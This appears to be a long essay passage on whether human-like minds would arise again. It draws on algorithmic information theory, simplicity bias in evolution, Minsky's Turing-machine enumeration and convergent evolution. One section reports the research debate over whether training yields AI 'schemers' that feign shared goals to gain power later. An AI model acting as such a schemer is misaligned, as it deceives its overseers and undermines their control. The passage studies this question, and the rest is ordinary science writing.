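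The human with every preference reversed, from the first section, is likewise close to us in bits, much as a photograph is close to its negative, but hardly human-like. Shared machinery can also bring very different organisms closer in bits. Yudkowsky points out that animals, plants and bacteria all have essentially the same ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine, and suggests that a petunia might resemble a human more than one AI design resembles another. Phil Goetz, a commenter, replied that every English document contains the word "the", but this doesn't make *Hamlet* more like a restaurant menu than like a play in another language.

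Similar minds can also be many bits apart. Landauer's estimate suggests that an adult may have retained a billion bits from experience. In that case, the bare human design is much closer to a chimpanzee's design than to an adult human. Two old friends with the same temperament could be hundreds of millions of bits apart because they remember different things.

Information distance can miss a similarity in temperament, even though Vitányi and colleagues prove that it picks up every similarity that any reasonable measure of distance does. If a reasonable measure puts two objects close together, information distance puts them at most slightly further apart. But to count as reasonable, a measure must allow only a limited number of objects near any given one. Similarity in temperament doesn't meet this condition, because one temperament is compatible with an unlimited number of different memories.

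*Clustering with Respect to the Information Distance* (2021) proves that a large set of objects can form a dense cluster only if they share a common core of information, which a short program can extract from any one of them. If all possible humans form such a cluster, the species-typical design is the natural candidate for its core.

### Counting minds and weighting them

Human-like minds' tiny share of mind space would make them improbable if some process picked minds at random, with every string equally likely, but no known process does this. Goertzel, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, accepts that a randomly chosen mind would probably not care about humans, but says that choosing one would be bizarre and difficult. People who build AI start from human data and human purposes, so they draw from a very biased part of the space.

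Gyges compares the argument from the size of mind space to a creationist argument about proteins. Creationists calculate that a working protein is extremely unlikely to assemble by chance, but evolution modifies proteins that already work. The proteins we use to see red and green, for instance, are about 96% similar. This is a sound objection to any inference from the size of mind space to the probability of a particular kind of mind. It doesn't affect the more modest claim in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay that very different minds are possible.

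The most detailed dispute about such inferences concerns whether AI systems will become schemers, which pretend to share their trainers' goals to gain power later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that many goals could lead an AI to scheme, while only a few specific goals would make it behave well for honest reasons, so training might well produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction.

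Their example is a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, which makes about 10^(430 million) ways to match problems with answers. Nearly all the ways that get the 992 training problems right get most of the others wrong. Such networks still learn to add, although judging by a simple count, they should memorise the training problems and fail on new ones. Researchers can make networks that fail on new cases by rewarding that failure, but ordinary training doesn't produce them.

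Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour one. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't happen", the rule gives every event a probability of 50%.

Carlsmith answered that counts still matter when we know nothing else. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without knowing Bob's tastes, it would be strange to feel sure that he didn't eat Chinese food. This is reasonable, but the count matters little once we learn what Bob likes. We know a fair amount about how evolution works and how people train AI, so when we reason about minds, we rarely know only the count.

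The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs instead of patterns of behaviour. Suppose one program's logic takes n bits, while another's takes 2n bits and uses m further bits to settle what it does in new cases. Among strings of 2n + m bits, 2^m encode the longer program, one for each setting of its m bits. The shorter program leaves n + m bits unused, so 2^(n+m) strings encode it. Counted this way, simple programs far outnumber complex ones, which would explain why networks learn to add. Hubinger thinks scheming could still be common, since a schemer needs only some long-term goal, and the details of that goal can be anything.

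Belrose replied that this is no longer indifference, because it builds in a strong preference for short programs. He also saw little reason to think that neural networks behave like the abstract computers in Hubinger's argument. Hubinger answered that the preference follows from treating each bit as a fair coin toss, as in the universal prior. He is right about the mathematics, but treating bits this way is still an assumption about how programs arise, and Belrose is right that a real process need not satisfy it.

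Neither of them applied the argument to human minds, but doing so changes the earlier calculation considerably. Suppose that the human design takes a billion bits and that the computer ignores whatever comes after a complete program. Then every trillion-bit string that begins with the human specification produces the human design, whatever its other 999 billion bits are, so one in 2^(10^9) strings produces it. This share is still negligible, but it is vastly larger than one in 2^(999,959,999,999), because most of these strings differ from h in many bits yet run as the same mind. Unlike the earlier share, it also depends on the length of the human description, and would be one in 2^(10^7) if that length were 10 million bits.

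Belrose's later work also supports a form of weighting, although it starts from neural networks rather than abstract computers. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, and many nearby settings of the weights produce almost the same behaviour. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the size of the region of similar behaviour around a given network. Networks that had overfitted their training data and did badly on new cases had smaller regions. This fits the hypothesis that simple behaviour takes up more of the space of possible weights, and that training finds it largely for this reason. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not pick networks exactly in proportion to the size of their regions, but they endorse weaker versions of the idea.

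They also estimated the chance of getting a network that behaves like Pythia 31M, a small language model, by picking its weights at random. It is about one in 10^(360 million), roughly the chance of 1.2 billion coin tosses all coming up heads. That is lower than the chance of producing a billion-bit human specification by tossing coins. Pythia 31M nevertheless exists because its developers started with one random network and improved it in small steps, instead of picking random weights until they found a set that worked.

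## Are designs with short descriptions more likely to arise?

Randomly drawn programs would almost never produce a human mind, but they would produce some objects far more often than others. An exact result in algorithmic information theory specifies how much more often, and the recurrence inference relies on it. Whether this result applies to minds depends on how closely evolution resembles a machine that runs random programs.

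### The universal prior and the coding theorem

Suppose we toss a fair coin to choose each bit of a program, then run the program on a universal computer. Any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(-n). The universal prior of an object x adds up these probabilities for all the programs that output x:

m(x) = Σ 2^(-|p|), summed over every program p that outputs x,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. For the total over all objects to stay at or below one, no program may be the beginning of another. This rule makes programs slightly longer but changes little else.

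If the shortest program for x has K(x) bits, that program alone contributes 2^(-K(x)), so m(x) is at least that large. Leonid Levin's coding theorem of 1974 adds that all the longer programs together can raise the total only by a constant factor:

2^(-K(x)) ≤ m(x) ≤ 2^(-K(x) + c).

This upper limit is less obvious. Suppose x has no program shorter than 1,000 bits, but has so many longer ones that its total weight is 2^(-900). Because all the weights add up to at most one, no more than 2^900 objects can weigh that much. We could run all programs side by side, number the objects in the order they reach that weight, and specify x by its number. That would take about 900 bits plus a short instruction, so x would have a program much shorter than 1,000 bits, which contradicts the assumption.

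A human design of 10^8 bits, which lies between the low and high estimates for the brain's innate design, has a weight of about 2^(-10^8), or one in 10^(30 million). If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had tested a new random program 10^43 times per second since the Big Bang, they would have made about 10^141 attempts. That would be enough to find a particular design of about 470 bits, but not one much longer. Chance alone would therefore never produce the human design a second time.

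This calculation provides a standard for what counts as a long description, which both inferences lacked. If designs arise only by chance, any description longer than a few hundred bits is long, so it doesn't matter whether the human design takes 10 million bits or a billion.

The coding theorem also limits the chance of getting a mind similar to ours, not just an exact copy. Let W be the chance that a random program produces some mind that a further d bits of program would turn into the human design. If we follow each random program with random bits, those bits make the right conversion with a probability of at least 2^(-d). This process would then produce the human design with a probability of at least W × 2^(-d), which the theorem limits to about 2^(-K). So W is at most about 2^(d − K). If K is 100 million bits and d is 40 million, the chance of getting any mind that close to ours is no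 more than about 2^(-60,000,000).

These figures show that the universal prior alone is not enough to conclude that human-like minds recur. They do not estimate how often such minds evolve, because evolution never had to find a whole design in one attempt. Natural selection keeps partial successes.

### A short description of one actual mind

The human mind may have a much shorter description than any figure given so far. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, considers mind-states, which are snapshots of a brain detailed enough to represent how it would act. If we assembled a mind-state with human characteristics at random, he argues, its Kolmogorov complexity would be comparable to the brain's memory capacity, which he puts at a petabyte or more. But two programs can also describe a mind-state that occurred in history. The first simulates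 the universe from the laws of physics, and the second finds a particular brain in the simulation and reads off its state. The idea of adding the two programs' lengths comes from the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, who calls the second program an observer localisation.

The part of this program that specifies where to look could be very short. The observable universe contains about 10^246 combinations of place and time, even if we divide it as finely as the Planck length and Planck time, the smallest scales at which current physics is thought to make sense. Choosing one takes about 820 bits. Nobody knows the length of the part that identifies a brain among the particles and extracts its state, but it could plausibly be far less than a petabyte.

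Leuenberger assumes that physics is deterministic, and the argument works only if the universe also began in a state with a short description. If chance events helped shape the human genome, the description must record them too, which could take as many bits as writing out the human design directly.

Even if the short description exists, it doesn't make human-like minds common. The same method gives a short description of everything that has ever happened, including the exact arrangement of pebbles on a beach one afternoon, but that is no reason to expect the same arrangement on other beaches. The description is short because the simulation produces the pebbles and the pointer only specifies their location.

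The more common a thing is, the shorter the pointer to it, but the effect is small. Suppose there are 10^22 planets. Pointing to one of them takes about 73 bits. If human-like minds live on a million of these planets and any of them will do, 53 bits are enough. So a millionfold difference in frequency changes the description by 20 bits, which would be too small to notice in any estimate of the total length. We would also need to know how common such minds are to calculate the saving.

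The universal prior gives the probability that a random program, drawn by coin tosses, outputs a given mind-state. Leuenberger uses it to weigh hypotheses about which mind-state an observer is in, for instance that we live in a simulation. This probability differs from the chance that a mind arises inside one universe, where the program is already fixed and the number of human-like minds depends on physics and evolution.

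### Simplicity bias in real processes

Evolution is somewhat like a computer that runs random programs. Mutations change genes without regard to the result, and development turns the genes into a body, much as a computer turns a program into an output. A monkey typing at random on a keyboard with M keys has a probability of 1/M^1000 of typing a particular string of 1,000 digits. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) point out that if a computer runs the typing as a program, the monkey can produce "01" repeated 500 times by typing a 21-character instruction, which raises the probability of getting that string to 1/M^21.

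Development is not a universal computer, so the coding theorem doesn't apply to it directly. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives a weaker version for any process that turns each of a finite number of inputs into a definite output. If we know the process f and the size n of its input space, we can run every input, list the outputs with their probabilities, and give the most probable outputs the shortest codes. An output x with probability P(x) gets a code of about −log₂ P(x) bits, so K(x|f,n), the length of the shortest description of x given f and n, can't be much longer than that. Therefore P(x) is at most about 2^(-K(x|f,n)).

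If the process has a short description itself, knowing it saves few bits, and K(x|f,n) is close to K(x). Since nobody can compute K(x), they replaced it with an estimate K̃(x) based on how well a standard compression method shortens the output. The result is

P(x) ≤ 2^(-aK̃(x) − b),

where a and b depend on the process but not on x. For RNA molecules of 55 letters, for example, a is 0.32. A shape that measures 30 bits more complex than another therefore has a limit nearly 800 times lower.

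The bound applies only if there are many outputs and far more inputs than outputs, the process is not linear, and it does not produce outputs that look random but have short descriptions, like the digits of pi. Most importantly, the process must be simple compared with its outputs. Dingle and colleagues tested this last condition with a 32 by 32 grid of random numbers that turned one string of 32 bits into another. Some outputs were much more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler, because the grid's arbitrary numbers determined which ones they were. When the team built grids by repeating a simple row, the bias towards simple outputs appeared.

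A complicated process is therefore biased towards certain outputs of its own. If animal development is full of arbitrary details accumulated over its history, it may readily produce certain brains that would be very unlikely under another system of development. Simplicity bias could then help to explain why related animals repeatedly evolve similar forms, but it would be less informative about life with a different biochemistry.

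The bound is also only an upper limit on an output's probability, so it requires complex outputs to be rare but allows simple ones to be rare too. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020) shows that outputs with probabilities far below the limit come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are not simple, so a randomly chosen input will usually give an output whose probability is near the limit, even if many possible outputs have probabilities far below it.

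### Proteins, RNA and yeast

Johnston and colleagues looked for this bias in products of evolution. Many proteins work in complexes of several units that stick together, and the team analysed 34,287 of these from a public database. They measured complexity by the number of different contact surfaces needed to assemble a complex. Among complexes of six units, simple and highly symmetric arrangements were by far the most common.

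Selection might have favoured symmetry, so they also simulated evolution in a way that ruled this out. In the simulation, genes specified square tiles that stick together by their edges to form flat shapes called polyominoes, and all 13,079,255 possible shapes of 16 tiles were equally fit. The 17 most symmetric shapes are about a millionth of the total, but they made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the simulated populations.

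This is because a symmetric shape can use the same tile many times. Fewer genes need particular values and the rest can vary freely, so many more genomes produce the shape. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), a review, lists an exponential bias towards simple forms among the properties that different models of the link between genes and traits share.

Such a bias can matter even when fitness differs. If mutations produce one form a million times as often as a slightly fitter one, the first may spread through a population before the second appears. Selection can also favour simple forms directly. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) argues that physical constraints are often simple, so the best solutions to them tend to be simple too. The prevalence of simple forms in nature is therefore, by itself, weak evidence for either explanation, which is why the simulation with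 equal fitness is valuable.

RNA allows a more direct comparison of natural designs with random ones. An RNA molecule folds into a shape that depends on its sequence of letters. Molecules of 30 letters have about 3 million possible shapes, and a database of functional RNA contained 17,603 of them. Johnston and colleagues generated random sequences and calculated their shapes. A shape's frequency among the random sequences had a correlation of 0.71 with its frequency in the database. For molecules of 100 letters, whose shapes they sorted into a few broad types, the correlation was 0.92.

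Their third case is closer to behaviour because the output is a pattern over time. The team randomly varied the 156 biochemical parameters in a model of yeast cell division and recorded how the concentration of one key molecular complex rose and fell. Simple curves came up most often, and the curve of real yeast was the simplest and most frequent of all. They caution that many of the other curves might not let the cell divide properly, so selection could also have contributed to the result.

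### Later tests and objections

A general objection is that "simplicity" can mean almost anything. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that any set of preferences amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language, because we can choose a language that gives short codes to whatever the process favours. So the claim that evolution prefers simple forms is empty unless we fix the measure of simplicity without looking at which forms are common.

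The RNA and yeast tests meet this requirement fairly well, since they use a standard compression method. The protein test meets it less well, because the number of contact surfaces is closely related to the number of mutations needed to make the complex. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, make a similar point about polyominoes and replace the tailored measure with a general one. They draw each shape on a grid, write a 1 for every filled square and a 0 for every empty one, and compress the string. Shapes that are simple by this measure are still more frequent.

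The main purpose of the study was to test a version of the bound that fits evolution better. Evolution starts from an existing organism, so the relevant probability is that a mutation turns form x into form y. The proposed limit on this probability is 2^(-aK̃(y|x) − b), where K̃(y|x) is the conditional complexity of y given x. A mutation can therefore easily produce a complicated form that closely resembles the existing one.

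Tests on five models gave mixed results. The weakest prediction is that changes become less frequent as conditional complexity increases. It held for about 95% of the starting patterns in a model of the daily biological clock and 92% of the starting shapes in a model of seal teeth. The figure was 49% for simplified proteins and 39% for polyominoes. The stronger predictions, that the limit falls in a straight line on a logarithmic scale and that the theory gives its slope in advance, failed more often. Surprisingly, although the grid of random numbers has no overall bias towards simple outputs, small changes to its input tended to produce outputs with low conditional complexity in 88% of cases.

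The tooth model is the most realistic of the five. It simulates how genes, cells and mechanical forces shape a tooth, and it produces teeth with few cusps much more often than teeth with many. Complex teeth require many parameters to have suitable values at once. Yet the model's complex teeth tend to change into other complex teeth more readily than the theory suggests. If brains behave similarly, a lineage that already has a complex brain may readily evolve many other complex variants.

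Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis (2026), in *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly*, extended the polyomino experiment to cubes that stick together by their faces. They sampled a billion rule sets and kept the 1.7% that reliably built one finite shape. Only one of the about 10^14 possible shapes of 20 cubes has all the symmetries of a cube, but about 1 in 30 of the rule sets that built a 20-cube shape built that one.

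Some of their results show that judging simplicity by eye can mislead. Four cubes in a row and four cubes in a square have equally many symmetries, and both are easy to describe in words. But the square was the most frequent of the seven four-cube shapes and the row was the least frequent. A square needs only one kind of cube, because four identical corners form a closed loop. A row of four needs three kinds, because identical cubes that join end to end would keep extending the row indefinitely. What counts as a short description depends on how the process builds things, just as K depends on the reference machine.

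Even if each simple shape is more likely than each complex one, simple shapes may not be more likely overall, because there are far more complex shapes. The perfectly symmetric shape of 20 cubes came up about as often, to within a factor of four, as all the shapes with no symmetry combined, which make up over 99.9% of the possible shapes. On a universal computer, the greater number of complex objects nearly cancels their lower individual probability, because there are about 2^K objects of complexity K, each with a probability of about 2^(-K). Simplicity bias could therefore make one particular simple design for a mind recur without making most minds simple.

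### How far these systems are from brains

The outputs in these experiments take far fewer bits to describe than a brain. It takes 24 bits to specify one of the 13 million shapes of 16 tiles, and 43 bits to specify one of the roughly 10^13 shapes that a 55-letter RNA can form. The lowest estimate for the innate design of a human brain is 10 million bits. The bound still makes sense at that size, but it only implies that a random genome is astronomically unlikely to produce any particular brain, which we already knew.

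The bound might be more informative about single evolutionary steps. Enlarging the cortex mostly repeats existing cell types, so it has a low conditional complexity and the bound allows it to occur often. The same reasoning suggests that mutations should rarely produce a new circuit with many specific connections. But this is an extrapolation, and nobody has measured how often mutations produce either kind of change in brains.

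Dingle and colleagues restrict their theory to discrete shapes and patterns, because a trait such as height or eye colour has no meaningful compressed length. It is unclear how to compress jealousy or sociability. Johnston and colleagues add that when many genes affect a trait, variation may be about equally easy in every direction, and their arguments may no longer hold. Many psychological traits are of this kind. The bias toward short descriptions matters most when something new first appears, such as a new type of circuit, and less for whether a species becomes more or less fearful.

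Evidence about development in general is scarce too. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* found simplicity bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures that grow on a computer screen according to a few numerical genes. It explains that real development will be harder to test than RNA or proteins, because researchers have much less data and their models are far harder to work with.

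Artificial neural networks are the closest of the tested systems to a brain. According to *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), they meet the conditions for the bound, since a short procedure can load a list of parameters into a network and compute what it does. But the outputs here are the functions a network computes with its connection strengths, and these functions correspond more closely to what an animal learns than to the design it inherits.

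### Minsky's counting machines

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, applied a related idea directly to minds in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). He argued that we could talk to intelligent aliens, provided they wanted to cooperate, because they would think in ways similar to ours. He called his arguments very weak but stated them boldly for brevity.

Minsky's sparseness principle states that when fairly simple processes produce two similar things, the two will tend to be identical. He based it partly on an experiment in which he and his student Daniel Bobrow set out to examine all possible computers in order, starting with the simplest Turing machines. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape and reads and writes symbols according to a table of rules.

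Among the first few thousand machines, some stopped, many erased their input, and most soon began repeating the same steps in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols one longer, again and again. Minsky called them A-machines and took this operation to be the seed of arithmetic. A machine that did something similar but not identical to counting would have to be much more complicated. So he expected any mind that develops by searching through simple processes to find counting long before it found an alternative.

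His explanation was that a few rules can have a vast number of consequences, but there aren't enough small sets of rules to generate every variation on them. If we try to alter arithmetic slightly, the change spreads. Suppose we leave out the number 4 and say that 2 plus 2 is 5. Then 5 has to be even, and once we have repaired everything else, we have only renamed the numbers. If we make 139 and 145 equal, 6 becomes zero and 4 plus 5 becomes 3, and the numbers are no longer useful for keeping track of things.

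Minsky then extended the claim to objects, causes and goals. Here he relied mostly on a second argument, which he called economics, that every intelligence has limited time, space and materials. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features, so a creature that didn't group them into objects would never see the same thing twice and could not learn from experience. Looking for causes helps it predict what its actions will do, and goals help it divide a hard problem into easier ones. He admitted that he couldn't prove that every problem-solver must work this way, but he knew of no other idea with comparable power.

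### Does the result depend on the machine?

Minsky's enumeration probably covered only the smallest class of Turing machines. According to Wolfram Science's *History [of Turing machines]*, in about 1961 he and others studied all 4,096 machines with two states and two colours. Such a machine has one rule for each of the four combinations of state and colour. Each rule specifies a colour to write, a direction to move and a new state, so there are eight options for each rule. That makes 8^4, or 4,096 machines, and specifying one takes 12 bits.

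Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, later examined the same 4,096 machines more closely. Exactly 17 of them add 1 to a number, and each uses one of three schemes. This supports Minsky's claim that separate simple machines often do the same thing. But Wolfram also found that the 4,096 machines compute 351 different functions, far more variety than Minsky described. On average, at most 12 machines compute each function, so adding 1 is more common than average, but we would need the counts for the other functions to know whether it stands out.

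Wolfram and Minsky also looked at different operations. Wolfram wrote numbers in binary, where adding 1 can require carrying a digit through the whole number. Minsky's machines lengthened a string by one symbol, which adds 1 only if we write numbers as rows of strokes. A Turing machine's tape makes lengthening a string very easy. Other kinds of simple systems behave differently. For instance, rules 15 and 30 of the cellular automata described earlier do nothing that looks like counting.

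Slightly larger Turing machines are also much more varied. One of the 2,985,984 machines with two states and three colours is universal, meaning that it can run any program, if it starts with a suitable pattern on its tape. Wolfram Science's *Universality in Turing Machines and Other Systems* reports that none of the 4,096 machines with two states and two colours can be universal. *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009), a survey of machines that run for a very long time before they stop, describes one with two states and five symbols that takes over 26 trillion steps and leaves only 143 marks on its tape. Minsky's search ended just before the machines became able to run any program, so it could not have found anything like a mind.

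The simplest ideas on one machine can be completely different from the simplest on another. The invariance theorem does not rule this out, because it only limits the difference in an idea's description length between machines to a constant. That constant may be hundreds of bits, and Minsky's principle is about ideas that take a dozen bits or so.

For arithmetic, though, there is a better argument that doesn't depend on any machine. In 1888 Richard Dedekind proved that all systems that satisfy the basic axioms of counting have the same structure. An alien that counts would therefore have the same whole numbers as we do, whatever it called them. The theorem doesn't show that aliens would count, but keeping track of food, rivals or offspring seems useful almost anywhere.

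The case for objects, causes and goals is weaker, because no enumeration has produced them. The theorem about competent agents in the previous section gives some support for causes, since it shows that such an agent must contain a model of how its actions change its world. But the theorem doesn't require the agent to divide the world into objects as we do, and the agent is given its goals. Minsky's point about the quadrillion subsets shows that a learner needs some way of grouping features, but it might group them in ways we would find very strange.

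### Does sparseness extend to emotions?

Minsky's list of what intelligent aliens would need includes subgoals, memory, planning and enough self-awareness to look after their own welfare. He did not claim that they would share our emotions. He warned that introspection is a poor guide to which ideas are simple, since much of what we find easy depends on very complex brain machinery. For example, standing on two feet feels easy to us but might astonish an alien. He also wrote that sparseness has to fail at some point, because complicated things can have many variations and alternatives.

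Human emotions are probably too complex for a search that tries the simplest machines first to be likely to find them. Such a search would reach a 12-bit counting machine within a few thousand attempts, but each further bit doubles the number of candidates. Specifying the hypothalamus, which controls many of our innate drives, might take about a million bits even with much of the detail left out. An enormous number of other million-bit specifications would produce drives that differ slightly from ours and work just as well.

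Parts of an emotion may still be simple. A rule such as "avoid whatever came before an injury" is short, and there may be few equally short rules that protect an animal as well. If so, many separately evolved minds could have something that functions like fear. But human fear also includes a particular facial expression, a racing heart and a readiness to learn to fear snakes, and sparseness gives no reason to expect any of these in an alien.

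## What does the repeated evolution of similar forms prove?

A design can evolve repeatedly without having a short description, if selection pushes different lineages towards it. Camera eyes evolved separately in vertebrates and in cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid. Yet a camera eye takes far more than a dozen bits to describe. It has an opening that lets in light, a lens that focuses the light on a sheet of sensitive cells, and nerves that carry the signal to a brain. A search that tried the simplest designs first would take a very long time to reach it.

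### How a long design can recur

We can express this using conditional complexity, although this is a reconstruction and not a published argument. Let x be a design, e the surroundings and way of life of the animals that evolve it, and a the ancestor they started from. The description length of x, K(x), can be very large even when K(x|e,a), its description length given e and a, is small. For example, describing the outline of a fast-swimming animal point by point takes many bits. But given the physics of water and the size of the animal, a short program could calculate the shape with the least drag. Natural selection reaches a similar shape by trial and error.

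Suppose e and a determine all but r bits of x, and chance settles the rest. A second lineage with the same ancestor and surroundings has about a 2^(-r) chance of getting the same r bits. If r is 10, about one lineage in a thousand arrives at x. If r is 1,000, we should expect none to. This probability doesn't depend on the total length K(x), so the rarity inference fails if it relies on K(x) alone. A human design of a billion bits could recur if our ancestry and way of life determined nearly all of them.

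Even if a form x has a short description given its environment e and ancestor a (a small K(x|e,a)), it may not evolve. Kolmogorov complexity ignores computing time, while selection moves in small steps and can stop at a design that no single mutation improves. It also matters whether the environment or the ancestor makes the description short. Related animals may converge on a form mainly because of what they inherited, and an alien that lived as they do wouldn't share that inheritance.

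### Eyes, swimmers and crabs

Vertebrate and cephalopod eyes have similar optics but differ in much of the rest. In a vertebrate eye, light passes through several layers of cells before it reaches the photoreceptors, the cells that detect it, whereas in a cephalopod eye it reaches them directly. *Transcriptome Analysis of Nautilus and Pygmy Squid Developing Eye* reports that the photoreceptors also differ in type, with stacked discs in vertebrates and tiny finger-like projections in invertebrates. The optics require a lens at a suitable distance from the retina, but the retina can face either way, and the two lineages evolved opposite arrangements.

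*A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* (Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports gene activity in 98,537 squid cells, most of them from the eyes and the parts of the brain that handle vision. The researchers found only four cell types in the retina. A vertebrate retina also contains neurons that process the image before sending it to the brain. The squid does this processing in its optic lobes, where the researchers found 26 main groups of cells. About a century ago, the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal noticed that the outer part of these lobes resembles the inner layers of our retina and called it the "deep retina". Similar processing therefore seems to have evolved in both squid and vertebrates, but in different organs.

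Vision doesn't require a camera eye. Yoshida and Ogura (2011), in *Genetic mechanisms involved in the evolution of the cephalopod camera eye*, note that other molluscs have mirror eyes, pinhole eyes or compound eyes. The nautilus, a relative of squid, has a pinhole eye with no lens. Image-forming eyes of some sort have evolved perhaps 40 times, so they are a much safer prediction for another planet than camera eyes.

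Fast swimmers are the clearest case of physics determining a shape. Sharks, tuna, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs all have a body that is thickest near the front and tapers towards a crescent-shaped tail. A very thin body has too much surface for its volume and loses energy to friction, while a very fat one leaves a turbulent wake. The best compromise depends on the properties of water, which are the same for all of them. Their ancestry still affects how they swim and breathe. Dolphins beat their tails up and down, just as their ancestors flexed their spines when running, while the others beat theirs from side to side. Dolphins also have to surface to breathe, as ichthyosaurs did, even though gills would let them stay underwater. Squid swim fast too, but by squirting water.

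The evidence from crabs is less clear. Wolfe, Luque and Bracken-Grissom (2021), in *How to become a crab*, count at least five separate origins of the crab-like body, which has a wide, flat shell and a bent abdomen. All of them occurred among decapods, the crustaceans that include lobsters and shrimp, and some lineages later lost the form. The count is also open to dispute. *A comprehensive and integrative reconstruction of evolutionary history for Anomura* finds three origins among hermit crabs and their relatives, but its family tree also suggests that the group's common ancestor was already crab-like. If so, these lineages returned to an old form. Scholtz (2014), in *Evolution of crabs*, argues that we call an animal a crab once it has enough crab features, so becoming one is a less dramatic change than people suppose.

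We also don't know what the crab shape is for. Wolfe told Scientific American that it may have no advantage of its own and could be a consequence of something else in the animal. If so, we couldn't name the feature of the environment that makes the shape's description short.

Crab-like bodies have evolved more than once, but sideways walking has not always evolved with them. Taniguchi, Inoue and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of sideways locomotion in crabs*, filmed one animal from each of 50 species of true crab and found that 35 species moved mainly sideways and 15 mainly forwards. They infer that sideways walking first appeared about 200 million years ago in a single lineage of true crabs, and that at least six of its branches later went back to walking forwards. Snow crabs probably then returned to walking sideways. Porcelain crabs, which evolved their crab-like bodies independently,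 mostly walk backwards, and king crabs walk forwards. A similar body is therefore weak evidence of similar behaviour, even among fairly close relatives.

### Would a replay give the same result?

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. He doubted that "anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again", even in a million replays. Blount, Lenski and Losos point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018) that Gould described the thought experiment in two ways. In one version, the replay starts from identical conditions, so only chance events such as mutations can change the outcome. In the other, something slightly different happens early on, and the question is how much it changes what follows.

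Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, expects replays to turn out much the same. He told the University of Cambridge that the number of possibilities in evolution is "more than astronomical", but that only an infinitesimal fraction of them work. This is close to saying that successful designs have low conditional complexity. He predicts that any Earth-like planet with life should evolve shark-like predators, pitcher plants and mushrooms, and that limbs, brains and intelligence are almost guaranteed. He argues that even if something like a human evolved on only one such planet in a hundred, there would be a very large number of human-like species.

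One of his examples shows why the dispute is hard to settle. He counts the "woodpeckerlike habits" of some lemurs as a convergence, but Blount and colleagues use the same comparison to illustrate a failure to converge. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both find and eat grubs in dead wood. The woodpecker digs them out with its beak, while the aye-aye hooks them out with a very thin finger.

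Both readings are correct at different levels of detail. "An animal that digs grubs out of dead wood" is a short description that fits both animals, while a full account of the woodpecker's skull fits only one. Adding detail to a description never increases the number of lineages that fit it. Gould could therefore be right about *Homo sapiens* and Conway Morris about something roughly analogous to a human. To test whether human-like minds recur, we would first have to decide how much detail "human-like" includes.

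In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Russell Powell argues that repeated evolution is good evidence against Gould only if the lineages did not rely on the same inherited developmental machinery, because that machinery may itself be an accident of history. The resemblance must also be specific enough to be informative. By this standard, crabs are weak evidence and camera eyes are stronger, although camera eyes also share some inherited machinery.

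Shermer, in *Will E.T. Look Like Us?*, reports the biologist Ernst Mayr's estimate that as many as 50 billion species have lived on Earth and only one became intelligent enough to build a civilisation. Mayr took this as evidence that high intelligence is very improbable. But at that rate, planets with as many species as Earth would each produce one such species on average. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied to Mayr that there may be many routes to intelligence, each unlikely, which together make it fairly probable. Sagan's reply supports the existence of intelligent aliens more than that of human-like ones, because different routes could lead to very different minds.

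### Replaying evolution in flasks

Biologists have since performed, on a small scale, the experiment Gould thought nobody could perform. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone, and by 2018 they had gone through more than 65,000 generations. They live in flasks with a limited supply of glucose. Every 500 generations the team freezes samples from each population, and it can revive these samples later.

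All twelve populations now grow faster than their ancestor and have larger cells. Mutations have accumulated in many of the same genes, but rarely at the same positions within those genes. Half of the populations also evolved much higher mutation rates. So the populations look similar when we describe them briefly, as having gained in growth rate, but less similar when we list their mutations.

After more than 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present, and its numbers grew several-fold. All twelve populations had citrate in their flasks from the start, but none of the other eleven had evolved this ability by 2018.

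Zachary Blount and his colleagues tested whether evolving the ability to use citrate took one extremely rare mutation or several in the right order. They revived bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and reran its evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only in populations that started from bacteria of generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier change must have made it more likely.

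Later work found that the ability to use citrate would have been slightly useful to the original strain, but mutants that had it would have lost out to mutants that used glucose much better. The mutations for using glucose then made the ability harmful. Further mutations made it slightly useful again, and some of these seem to have helped the bacteria feed on acetate, a waste product. By then no strongly beneficial mutations were sweeping through the population, so the citrate users survived long enough to improve.

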